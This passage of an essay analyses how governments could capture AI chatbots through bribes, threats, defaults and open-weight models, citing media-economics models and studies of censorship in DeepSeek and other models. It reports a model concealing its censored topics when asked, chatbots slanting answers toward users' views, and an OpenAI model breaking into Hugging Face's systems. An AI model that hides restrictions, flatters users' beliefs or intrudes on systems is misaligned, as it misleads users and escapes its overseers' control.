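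In a country whose government has already shaped public opinion through schools and television, competing chatbots that tried to please their users would confirm what the government had taught them, even if no one bribed or threatened the providers. Mullainathan and Shleifer describe something similar in political spin, where whoever presents the facts first can shape the beliefs that later reports cater to.

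When readers disagree, competing newspapers slant their reports in opposite directions. If readers' beliefs range from −1 to 1, one newspaper slants towards −1.5 and the other towards 1.5, beyond the beliefs of even the most extreme readers, because newspapers that differ more can charge higher prices. The average reader then gets a more slanted report than a monopolist would print. But someone who reads both newspapers gets all the facts, since each prints what the other leaves out. Many chatbots are free, so their providers may have less incentive to take extreme positions. The opposite voting recommendations that Convovo got from Grok and GPT slightly resemble this result, though nobody has shown that either company was trying to attract those voters.

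Slant of this kind reduces accuracy, but it also hinders anyone who wants to control opinion, because a provider that follows its users' beliefs is not choosing them. Besley and Prat mention an earlier version of their model in which ideologically divided media were more expensive to silence as a whole, if people were willing to switch outlets.

A chatbot, unlike a newspaper, can adapt its answer to each user. In the formula, each reader then has a newspaper that uses her own value of b. The Decoder warns that such personalised answers could reinforce people's existing beliefs and splinter public debate, though it adds that chatbots can also expose people to more perspectives. A uniform slant would work poorly on a splintered public. If a model leans towards whatever each user thinks, critics of the government will get answers that suit them, and a provider that wanted to push everyone in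 one direction would have to give up some of the personalisation its users enjoy.

This resistance has limits. A provider could let its model adapt to users on most subjects but make exceptions for a few, such as the last election. People also won't learn about a scandal they have never heard of just because a model adapts to their beliefs. And personalised answers make steering harder to detect, because two users who compare different answers can't tell whether the model was adapting to them or following the provider's instructions.

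### When a threat replaces a bribe

The politician in Besley and Prat's model can only offer rewards, but a government that decides who may operate in its country can threaten providers instead, which changes the calculation.

Suppose a provider earns 100 a year in a country, mostly from people who want help with homework or computer code. The government will ban it if its model answers certain political questions honestly. A banned provider can't attract users there by being honest, so it mainly has to weigh the lost 100 against its reputation elsewhere. If censoring its model would lose it 10 in revenue from customers abroad, it will obey. Every other provider in that position will obey too, whether there are three or fifty, so the government can control them all through one regulator without paying any of them.

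Competition makes bribery more expensive because a government has more providers to bribe, but it can also make a threat to ban a disobedient provider more credible. If a single company supplied all of a country's chatbots, banning it would leave offices and schools without a tool they depend on. If five similar companies shared the market, banning one would inconvenience about a fifth of users, who could switch to the four that obeyed.

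Competing providers can all be subject to the same government rules, as in China, where the rules for chatbots apply to every company that serves the public. Ball and Hackemann note that Google and other large technology companies earlier agreed to censor their products and search results to reach Chinese users. They also cite reports that governments in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran have tried to influence models or to develop their own in line with official politics.

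A small country has less leverage over providers. A provider that earns little there may leave rather than build a censored version and explain it to its other customers. But this doesn't help the people who live there much, because they lose the uncensored model either way unless they can get around the block. Blocking foreign models also makes ordinary bribery easier, because it leaves fewer providers and removes the ones that were hardest to influence.

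Bans can still backfire, as China's block on Instagram did. Where independent courts would overturn a politically motivated ban, the government has to go back to offering favours, and the number of providers matters again. Competition is therefore a much better defence in a weakening democracy than in an established dictatorship. Prat similarly proposes regulating media ownership in *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* (Knight First Amendment Institute), but accepts that even the strictest limits can't stop a sufficiently powerful autocrat from capturing the media.

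Ball and Hackemann nevertheless want to preserve a variety of models. They argue that no model will ever be completely neutral, so people can only approach neutrality by choosing among different models, as they do with newspapers. They add that knowing a model's slant is of little use to someone who has no alternative. This remedy works only if the models differ. Rival companies that have trained on the same state-media text can share a slant that no government paid them to adopt, leaving users no competitor without that slant to switch to.

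### Users who do not notice or do not leave

An honest provider can gain users only if people realise that other providers' answers are distorted. Most participants in the writing-assistant experiment did not notice the assistant's slant, and omissions should be even harder to spot.

Besley and Prat's model can account for this with one extra number, f, the share of the audience that would notice a distortion and move to an honest rival. An outlet that reports honestly while the others distort then gains only f·a, so the price of its silence falls to τfa. The table uses the earlier values of 10 for the audience and 60 for the office.

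| Share who notice and leave (f) | τ | Price of one provider's silence | Cost for five providers | Providers needed before silence is too expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 | 15 | 75 | 5 |
| All | 1 | 10 | 50 | 7 |
| One in five | 1.5 | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| One in five | 1 | 2 | 10 | 31 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on users noticing and leaving. If only one in five would do so, a country would need 21 independent providers to get the protection that five gave before. That many companies are unlikely to train leading models. Many small chatbot services wouldn't help either if they all ran on the same few providers' models.

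The model also assumes that all voters hear about a scandal once one newspaper publishes it. That is reasonable for newspapers, because other people repeat the story, but it fits chatbots badly, because only the person who asked sees a chatbot's honest answer. Silencing the two most popular chatbots might therefore be enough for a government, whereas silencing two newspapers out of five would achieve nothing. The honest chatbot would matter more if a journalist used it to find the story and then published it.

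Even users who notice a slant in a chatbot's answers may keep using it. A chatbot that has stored details of a user's projects, family and writing style is more useful to her than a new one would be, so she might put up with a few doubtful answers about politics rather than start again. The more a provider stores about its users, the further it can presumably slant its answers before they leave.

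A user can keep her usual assistant for work and put a political question to another one, often for free. This makes comparing answers much easier than subscribing to a second newspaper was. But it also weakens the penalty for slanted answers, because the first provider still has the customer after losing one question.

### How much attention chatbots have

Whether this gives a provider much power depends on how many other sources its users have. In *Media Power*, Prat (2015) measures this by attention share. He divides each voter's attention equally among the news sources she uses, then averages each source's share over all voters. A voter who uses four sources gives each 25% of her attention, and a voter who uses only one gives it 100%.

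The Knight First Amendment Institute essay illustrates attention share with an invented country of 20 million people and two television channels, each with 10 million viewers. The first channel's viewers have no other source of news. Half of the second channel's viewers also read a newspaper, and the other half use three other sources. The two channels would have equal ratings, but the first has an attention share of 50% and the second has 18.75%.

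In the simplest version of Prat's index, a source's power is proportional to

A / (1 − A),

where A is its attention share. This gives 1 for the first channel and 0.23 for the second, so the first is more than four times as powerful with the same number of viewers.

The index is an upper limit because it assumes that the owner cares only about winning an election and that the audience stays when the reporting becomes biased, which believers in competition dispute. On these assumptions, Prat calculated that in 2012 News Corp, then the parent company of Fox News, could have won an American election for a candidate who would otherwise have lost by 22 percentage points. When he adjusted the index to match the effect DellaVigna and Kaplan had found for Fox News, the results were about a tenth as large, but News Corp still had a 9% chance of being able to swing a presidential election.

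Chatbots get far less attention than that. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means for journalism* (2026) reports that the share of people who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% call them their main source. The University of Oxford says the survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Growth was strongest in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports that use was not rising in Britain or the United States.

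On these figures, if the 10% who get news from chatbots also use four other sources on average, chatbots together have an attention share of roughly 2%. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 22% of people in six countries used ChatGPT every week, compared with 34% who used any such system. This suggests that the leading chatbot has perhaps two thirds of the chatbots' share, or about 1.3%. By comparison, Columbia Business School reports that in each of the 36 countries that Kennedy and Prat studied, at least one media organisation had an attention share of 8% or more.

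The people who get news from chatbots are also among the hardest to mislead in this way. Use is highest among those who follow the news most intensively (18%, against 7% of those who look at it once a day), and they probably have many other sources. Prat found that older people, people with low incomes and people who did not go to college tend to rely on fewer sources. The oldest group in the Reuters Institute's survey used chatbots for news the least (5%, against 17% of the youngest).

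However, attention to news is a narrow measure of political influence. In its 2025 survey of six countries, the Reuters Institute found that only 6% of people used generative AI to get news, a small fraction of those who used it at all. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a constitutional reform for an essay would probably not count this as getting news.

Chatbots also influence how people judge their other sources. A third of the people who use them for news ask them whether a source is reliable. This use ranks especially high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is not free, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. Prat's index treats each source as separate, so it can't measure a chatbot's power to persuade someone to stop believing a newspaper. A slanted chatbot in Turkey could reduce trust in an independent newspaper, and an honest chatbot could help readers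 recognise propaganda.

Some survey evidence suggests that providers need their users' trust. Among people who use chatbots for news, 44% trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of non-users. In countries where more people trust chatbots, people also use them more for news, and this link is much stronger than for social media. A provider that damaged that trust might therefore lose its audience. But the survey covered chatbots in general, so it doesn't show that people leave a distrusted chatbot for a better one. They may just as easily go back to television. Trust also wouldn't fall if nobody noticed that a chatbot's answers were slanted.

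Users check some chatbot answers. In 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about this, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. That is a little under half of the chatbot users, if they remember their habits correctly. They were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news. Such checking should make it risky for a provider to fabricate claims, but it protects less against omission, since a chatbot provides no link to a story it has left out.

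Competition law may not stop one owner from accumulating attention. Regulators normally ask whether a merger would raise prices, and a chatbot and a television channel hardly compete on price. In 2017 the European Commission found no competition problem in 21st Century Fox's plan to buy the broadcaster Sky. The British authorities, who also considered the effect on the variety of news sources, recommended allowing the deal only if Fox sold all of Sky News, because the Murdoch family already controlled two British newspapers. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes a separate review of this kind for all media mergers. Such a review would add together the shares of attention held by Grok and X, both of which Musk already owns.

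### Defaults and school contracts

Competition for users works only if users choose between models, and many read AI-generated answers without choosing the model that wrote them. By March 2026, Google had introduced AI Overviews, summaries that appear above its search results, in every country in the Reuters Institute's survey except France. Google turns them off for some searches about breaking news, but people searching for background on the same events may still see them. Someone who has never opened a chatbot can therefore get a political answer from Google's model by searching with Google.

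Phone makers can also choose which provider's model runs the assistant built into a phone. The providers still compete, but for a contract with the phone maker. Users can change the default, but they have little reason to if the answers seem fine. A government that wants to influence those answers may need to approach only the company that sets the default.

Governments can also choose the default provider themselves. El Salvador plans to bring Grok into its schools, and a pupil whose school uses Grok can't choose another provider for her lessons. She might use a different chatbot at home, if her family has internet access and she sees a reason to compare the two.

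In Besley and Prat's model, a newspaper that defies the government may win a larger audience. A school contract reverses this incentive, because a provider that defies the education ministry could lose every pupil at once. Rival companies would then compete to please the ministry, and a minister who wanted a more favorable account of the president could ask for it when the contract came up for renewal. He would not need to pay the provider secretly, because the government already has an ordinary reason to pay it.

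None of this implies that El Salvador has asked for slanted answers, and a chatbot could help a school that is short of teachers. But pupils would use it for years, in subjects such as history on which most have no settled opinions. A ministry could reduce the risk by buying access to two models from different countries and having pupils compare their answers. It could also publish the system prompt and any changes it had requested, so that parents and journalists could check them.

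## Whether open models prevent control or spread it

A school that uses Grok depends on xAI for every answer Grok gives its pupils. Open-weight models can remove this dependence, because anyone with suitable hardware can download, alter and run them without the provider's permission. Supporters of open models think this limits any provider's power to slant answers, since others can offer a version without the slant. But governments can also download and alter these models, and Chinese companies make most of the best ones.

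### LeCun's case for open platforms

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to work at Meta, argued for open models at the United Nations' Open Source Week in 2026 (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and he considers it dangerous for culture and democracy if a handful of American and Chinese companies own those assistants. He argues that a neutral assistant can't solve the problem, because "there is no such thing as an unbiased AI system". In his view, people therefore need many different assistants for the same reason that they need a varied press.

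Most countries can't afford to train a leading model. Some have trained their own, but LeCun calls the results good rather than great, and he thinks people will use the best system available. He proposes an open model that many countries would train together and that could eventually outperform the companies' models. Anyone could adapt it to a particular population without paying to train a model from scratch.

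LeCun says the market will push in this direction anyway. In the late 1990s, people starting a website had to buy hardware and an operating system from companies such as Sun Microsystems. Within a few years, cheap standard machines running open-source software had replaced these products. He adds that most phones other than iPhones now run an open-source operating system.

The phone example also counts against him. Google leads the development of that operating system, Android, and its open code has not stopped Google and the phone makers from deciding which assistant comes with the phone. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) points out another weakness in the comparison with open-source software. Programmers can contribute to open-source software by giving their time, but training a model also requires somebody to pay for expensive chips and electricity.

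LeCun's premise is also still a forecast, since only 1% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey called chatbots their main source of news. If the forecast is right, the rest of his argument still depends on whether countries can build a good model together and whether adapting it produces assistants that differ in ways that matter.

### Project Tapestry

LeCun is chief science adviser to an attempt to build such a model. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) describes a consortium whose partners keep their own data and computers. Each partner trains a copy of a shared model on its local text, then sends only the changed parameters to a central core. The core merges the copies and sends back an improved model, and the cycle repeats. A partner can make its own version, which the project calls a "sovereign derivative".

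The simplest way to merge the copies is to average each parameter:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ,

where θᵢ is the parameter's value in partner i's copy, wᵢ is that partner's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a parameter is 0.8 in an Indian partner's copy and 0.4 in an Australian partner's, and the Indian copy counts for three quarters because it learned from three times as much text. The merged value is 0.7. With this method, whoever sets the weights decides how much each country's text influences the shared model.

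Merging real models is harder. In the AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*, Dean Wampler of IBM lists merging among the project's main difficulties, along with differences in hardware and the risk that the model memorises private data.

The project published its first results on 1 September 2026. Sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained models together without moving any training data. When the sites merged their copies of the model half as often, with the same total training, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. A country with little hardware might therefore have little influence on the shared model, although the project is meant to give such countries more of a say.

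Not sharing training data protects privacy but makes slant harder to trace. If one partner trained on its government's scripted news, the others would get the resulting slant but couldn't inspect the text. Waight and colleagues could find scripted Chinese news in CulturaX only because that dataset is public.

The consortium behind the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It will attempt a leading model in summer 2027 at the earliest, if it can find enough money, data and chips. Until then, it will adopt an existing open-weight model as its base, according to the project's technical website. If it chose the most capable one, which would probably be Chinese, it would have to check the model for Chinese restrictions before passing it on.

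### The ACLU's three tests

In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), borrows a distinction from George Orwell, who thought that tanks favour despots because they are complex and expensive, while muskets favour democracy. To tell whether language models are becoming a technology of freedom or of control, Stanley suggests watching who can train the models people want, whether people can run them on their own hardware, and whether open models stay competitive with closed ones.

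The effect of open models on who controls training depends on the stage. Few organisations can build a model as capable as the leading ones, but far more can change how an existing model answers political questions. GPT-4 reportedly cost over $100 million to train, and pretraining still took most of the computing power when Stanley (2025) wrote *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*. He was hopeful that they would not, because larger pretraining runs seemed to be bringing smaller gains and many organisations could afford the tens of millions of dollars that the most advanced post-training cost. Yet the leading companies have kept improving their models. On Epoch AI's (2026) index of general capability, OpenAI's best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro the following April.

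Running a model locally has become realistic for individuals. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. Someone with such a card can ask about a banned party without any company reading the question or changing the answer. But a local model has no information about this week's protest unless it can search the web, and the search engine's owner could then read the query or change the results. Search seems to have caused much of Grok's preference for Republican candidates.

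Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on what researchers measure.

| Published | Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
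| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag in general capability may be longer than four months. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. Doubling Epoch's four months would give roughly the eight months that CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the analysis warns that outside companies may run open models badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

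Open models' lag behind closed ones can also mean either a delay in time or a gap in performance. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model then available scored 60. Open models have since become more useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

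A lag of even a year hardly matters for political questions, because a model doesn't need the latest coding skills to explain what happened in Tiananmen Square. The lag has more effect on which assistant people choose. If LeCun is right that people use the best one, most will choose a closed model for their work and then ask it about politics too.

Open models may also be keeping up only because of Chinese companies. In Epoch's May figures, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 152, while gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 141. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, suspects that Chinese industrial policy supports these companies, though he says outsiders can't tell how much they depend on the state. He adds that if the companies trained their models on the output of closed ones, as some American firms allege, the closed providers have covered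 part of the development cost. Open models could fall behind if either source of support ended.

### What happens when others alter a model

In 2025, the AI search company Perplexity made the best-known attempt to remove a government's restrictions from an open model by releasing R1 1776, an altered version of DeepSeek R1. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in R1, reports that the new version discussed politically sensitive subjects openly and reasoned as well as the original. Perplexity could not have done this with a closed model, so R1 1776 is good evidence for LeCun's view.

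A later paper, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), searched for whatever topics a model refuses instead of checking a fixed list. A 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 resisted censorship at full precision. But a compressed copy, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory, again gave refusals that matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Perplexity's own fixed test had found the model free of political censorship. People who run models at home often use compressed copies, so they could get restrictions that the company believed it had removed. This result is for one model, and other alterations may survive compression.

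Restrictions can also spread to models from other countries. Rager and colleagues compared Meta's Llama with a version that DeepSeek had trained further to reason like R1. Only DeepSeek's version showed signs of having been trained to censor criticism of the Communist Party. In 96% of its refusals, it skipped the reasoning it normally writes before an answer. It sometimes also skipped the reasoning before longer answers that agreed with official positions, as if it had memorised them. When the researchers asked the model directly which topics it refused, it did not reveal these, so a company that adopted it might not discover them by asking.

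*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) found that DeepSeek's models, including a Llama trained in this way, had the three highest average bias scores. But the Llama scored 0.246 and Claude Opus scored 0.238, a difference too small to be much evidence of inheritance. The comparison by Rager and colleagues is more convincing because both versions started from the same Llama.

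*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the spread of such restrictions into other companies' products "censorship leakage", and warns that their users may not know about it. How much leaks depends partly on where the restriction is. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and measured how much its answers differed from those of other, mostly Western, models. R1 stood out in all ten categories of question, but a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Neither copy stood out on sensitive American subjects.

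The difference could come from a filter or an instruction that Amazon didn't use. If so, users of Amazon's copy escaped part of the censorship without anyone retraining the model. But changing the host does not always help. When the Oversight Board used DeepSeek's models through American cloud services, they still refused about a third of its requests about repressive governments.

The restrictions also persist in DeepSeek's newer open models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with requests involving ordinary political claims and with requests involving criticism of China of the kind found in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the ordinary requests and 18% of those critical of China. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the drop was 55 percentage points.

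The usual methods of undoing censorship in a model may not always work. Stanley (2025) notes in *Open vs. Closed* that post-training restrictions train a model to withhold information it has learned, but if a developer removes the material before pretraining, there is nothing to recover. Anyone altering the model would have to work out what was missing and then supply it. Most open-weight models come without their training data, so publishing the parameters does not reveal such gaps.

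### National and regional models

A country that distrusts both American and Chinese providers can train its own model or adapt someone else's. Switzerland's public research institutes trained Apertus and released its training data and methods as well as its parameters. Singapore's national AI programme made SEA-LION mostly by adapting foreign open models to Southeast Asian languages, and one version is based on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

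Adapting a foreign model saves money, but the adapted model may inherit its original maker's politics. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small test of ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, which all six Chinese models failed. Qwen3 Max, a larger Qwen model, gave no acceptable answer in Chinese or English. SEA-LION may answer differently, since Singapore's developers trained their version further, but they would need to check.

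Training a national model costs far more. Whalesbook's *BharatGen Joins Global 'Project Tapestry' AI Consortium* reports that in April 2026 BharatGen, an Indian project, secured 988.6 crore rupees (very roughly $100 million) from the national AI programme. That is about what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train three years earlier. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) argues that countries can't have meaningful independence without models as good as the best. Reliable user counts for Apertus and SEA-LION are hard to find, so it is unclear whether either has drawn many people away from foreign chatbots.

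A model from a local developer does not necessarily reflect local values either. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared six Indian models with six global ones, using nationally representative surveys and questions about everyday practices, and concluded that even the Indian models lacked cultural alignment. Some of the Indian models were adapted from global ones. Further pretraining on culturally specific text changed how Tapestry's model answered surveys about values, but had no significant effect on its behaviour in open-ended use.

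LeCun's argument depends on adapted models differing as newspapers do, but these results suggest that many would still share the outlook of the model they were adapted from. Changing a model's answers on a particular subject is much easier, as Bhatia and colleagues found with immigration and as DeepSeek's version of Llama illustrates. Open models may therefore add less cultural diversity than LeCun hopes, while letting governments control answers about an election or a protest.

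LeCun includes governments among those who could "fine tune it for their own purpose". The project promises each partner a version that it fully owns and controls. Participants in its first workshop came from the European Union, Britain, India and Japan, but also from Kazakhstan, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. They belonged to universities and companies, and there is no sign that they want to censor anyone. But Vietnam's government has reportedly tried to influence models or develop its own, and it could require changes to a Vietnamese version as easily as China's government requires changes to DeepSeek.

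A good national assistant would also make it easier to ban foreign ones, because people would have less reason to get around the block than they had when China blocked Instagram. Before open models, only a country with a very strong technology industry could have built a good assistant of its own.

Citizens of such a country could still download an unaltered model, which is harder to block than a website because people can pass copies around on a memory stick. This would help dissidents and journalists. Most other people probably wouldn't bother. When Chen and Yang gave Beijing students free access to foreign news, most didn't read it.

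### China's open models as soft power

Andrew Ng draws the opposite lesson to LeCun from the spread of open models, because he thinks they give China the kind of soft power that Hollywood gave America. In the conversation that Gardels reports, he says that people across Africa use DeepSeek and a few other Chinese models far more than American ones. He gives no figures, and wide adoption could mean either that many people chat with DeepSeek's app or that software companies build products on its parameters. These would have quite different political effects, because DeepSeek can change its app's answers at any time, whereas a local company can alter its own copy of the model.

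Price is one reason to choose a Chinese model, and the risk of losing access to American ones may be another. Ng says that when the White House temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, governments saw that they could lose American AI overnight. No one can take back an open model that a government has already downloaded.

This also limits what China gains. Once a Kenyan company runs its own copy of Kimi, Chinese officials can't change how that copy describes a new protest in Hong Kong. The copy keeps whatever slant it had when it was downloaded. That slant is concentrated on a few subjects, such as Taiwan and the Communist Party, that rarely come up in a farming or banking app. Users abroad might become less critical of China's government, but their own government would still decide who rules them.

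Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese computer scientist, told Gardels that every culture will restrict its models in its own way, citing sensitivity about race and gender in the West and blasphemy in Islamic countries. Gardels thinks China's open models are attractive partly because they can be adapted to local circumstances. If buyers adapt them, the Chinese slant may fade, though a local authority's slant may replace it.

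But many adopters will probably change the models very little. In their review of the arguments about openness, *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics*, Paris, Guo and Moon note that open models can reinforce existing power by locking developers into one company's model and the tools around it. A company that has built its products on Qwen may find it easier to use the next Qwen than to switch, and each new version can bring new restrictions.

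Most people will never run a model themselves. They use hosted services, as the popularity of ChatGPT suggests, and whoever hosts an open model chooses its system prompt and filters. Openness still helps these users indirectly, because companies can start a chatbot service without training a model. In Besley and Prat's terms, cheaper entry means more outlets for a politician to silence. This protects users only if the new services remove the slants they inherit and people use those services.

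### The security case for restricting open models

The strongest reason to restrict open models is the risk of misuse, which is separate from the political question. A provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, block a dangerous user and withdraw the model. Paris and colleagues explain that the developer of an open model loses this control on release, and that users can bypass its safeguards. The developer therefore cannot undo a mistake. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told Gardels that he worries about the spread of open models for this reason and wants safeguards that nobody can remove.

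Artzi accepts that closed models can also be misused, but compares keeping a model closed to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table. He adds that victims can hold a company responsible when it runs the model. After an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, Hugging Face could turn to OpenAI for compensation. The break-in also shows that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe.

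LeCun thinks people greatly overstate these dangers, and compares restricting AI for security reasons to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century. Paris and colleagues also say that some of the feared misuse still lacks empirical support. But the evidence for cyberattacks has grown. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders can use the same model to look for weaknesses, but they have to get each fix onto millions of computers, while an attacker needs only one that is still unprotected.

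The printing press comparison fits political text better than it fits a program that attacks browsers. A government could in principle restrict only models above some level of dangerous capability and leave older and smaller ones available, which can already discuss elections and massacres. The loss of diversity would then be small at first, but it would grow if people moved to much better closed assistants for their work and stopped using the open ones, as LeCun's own assumption about the best system implies.

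If the United States stopped its companies from releasing capable open models and China did not restrict its own, foreign governments and companies that wanted an open model would have even fewer alternatives to Chinese ones. This would make Ng's worry about soft power more serious, and attackers could still download the Chinese models.

Artzi sees an advantage in a stable group of large companies, because governments can regulate and certify them more easily. A president who wanted favours from providers would also value this, because he would have fewer companies to win over. A law that set measurable limits on dangerous capabilities and let developers challenge a ban in an independent court would make it harder for officials to use security as a pretext for removing a model whose politics they dislike.
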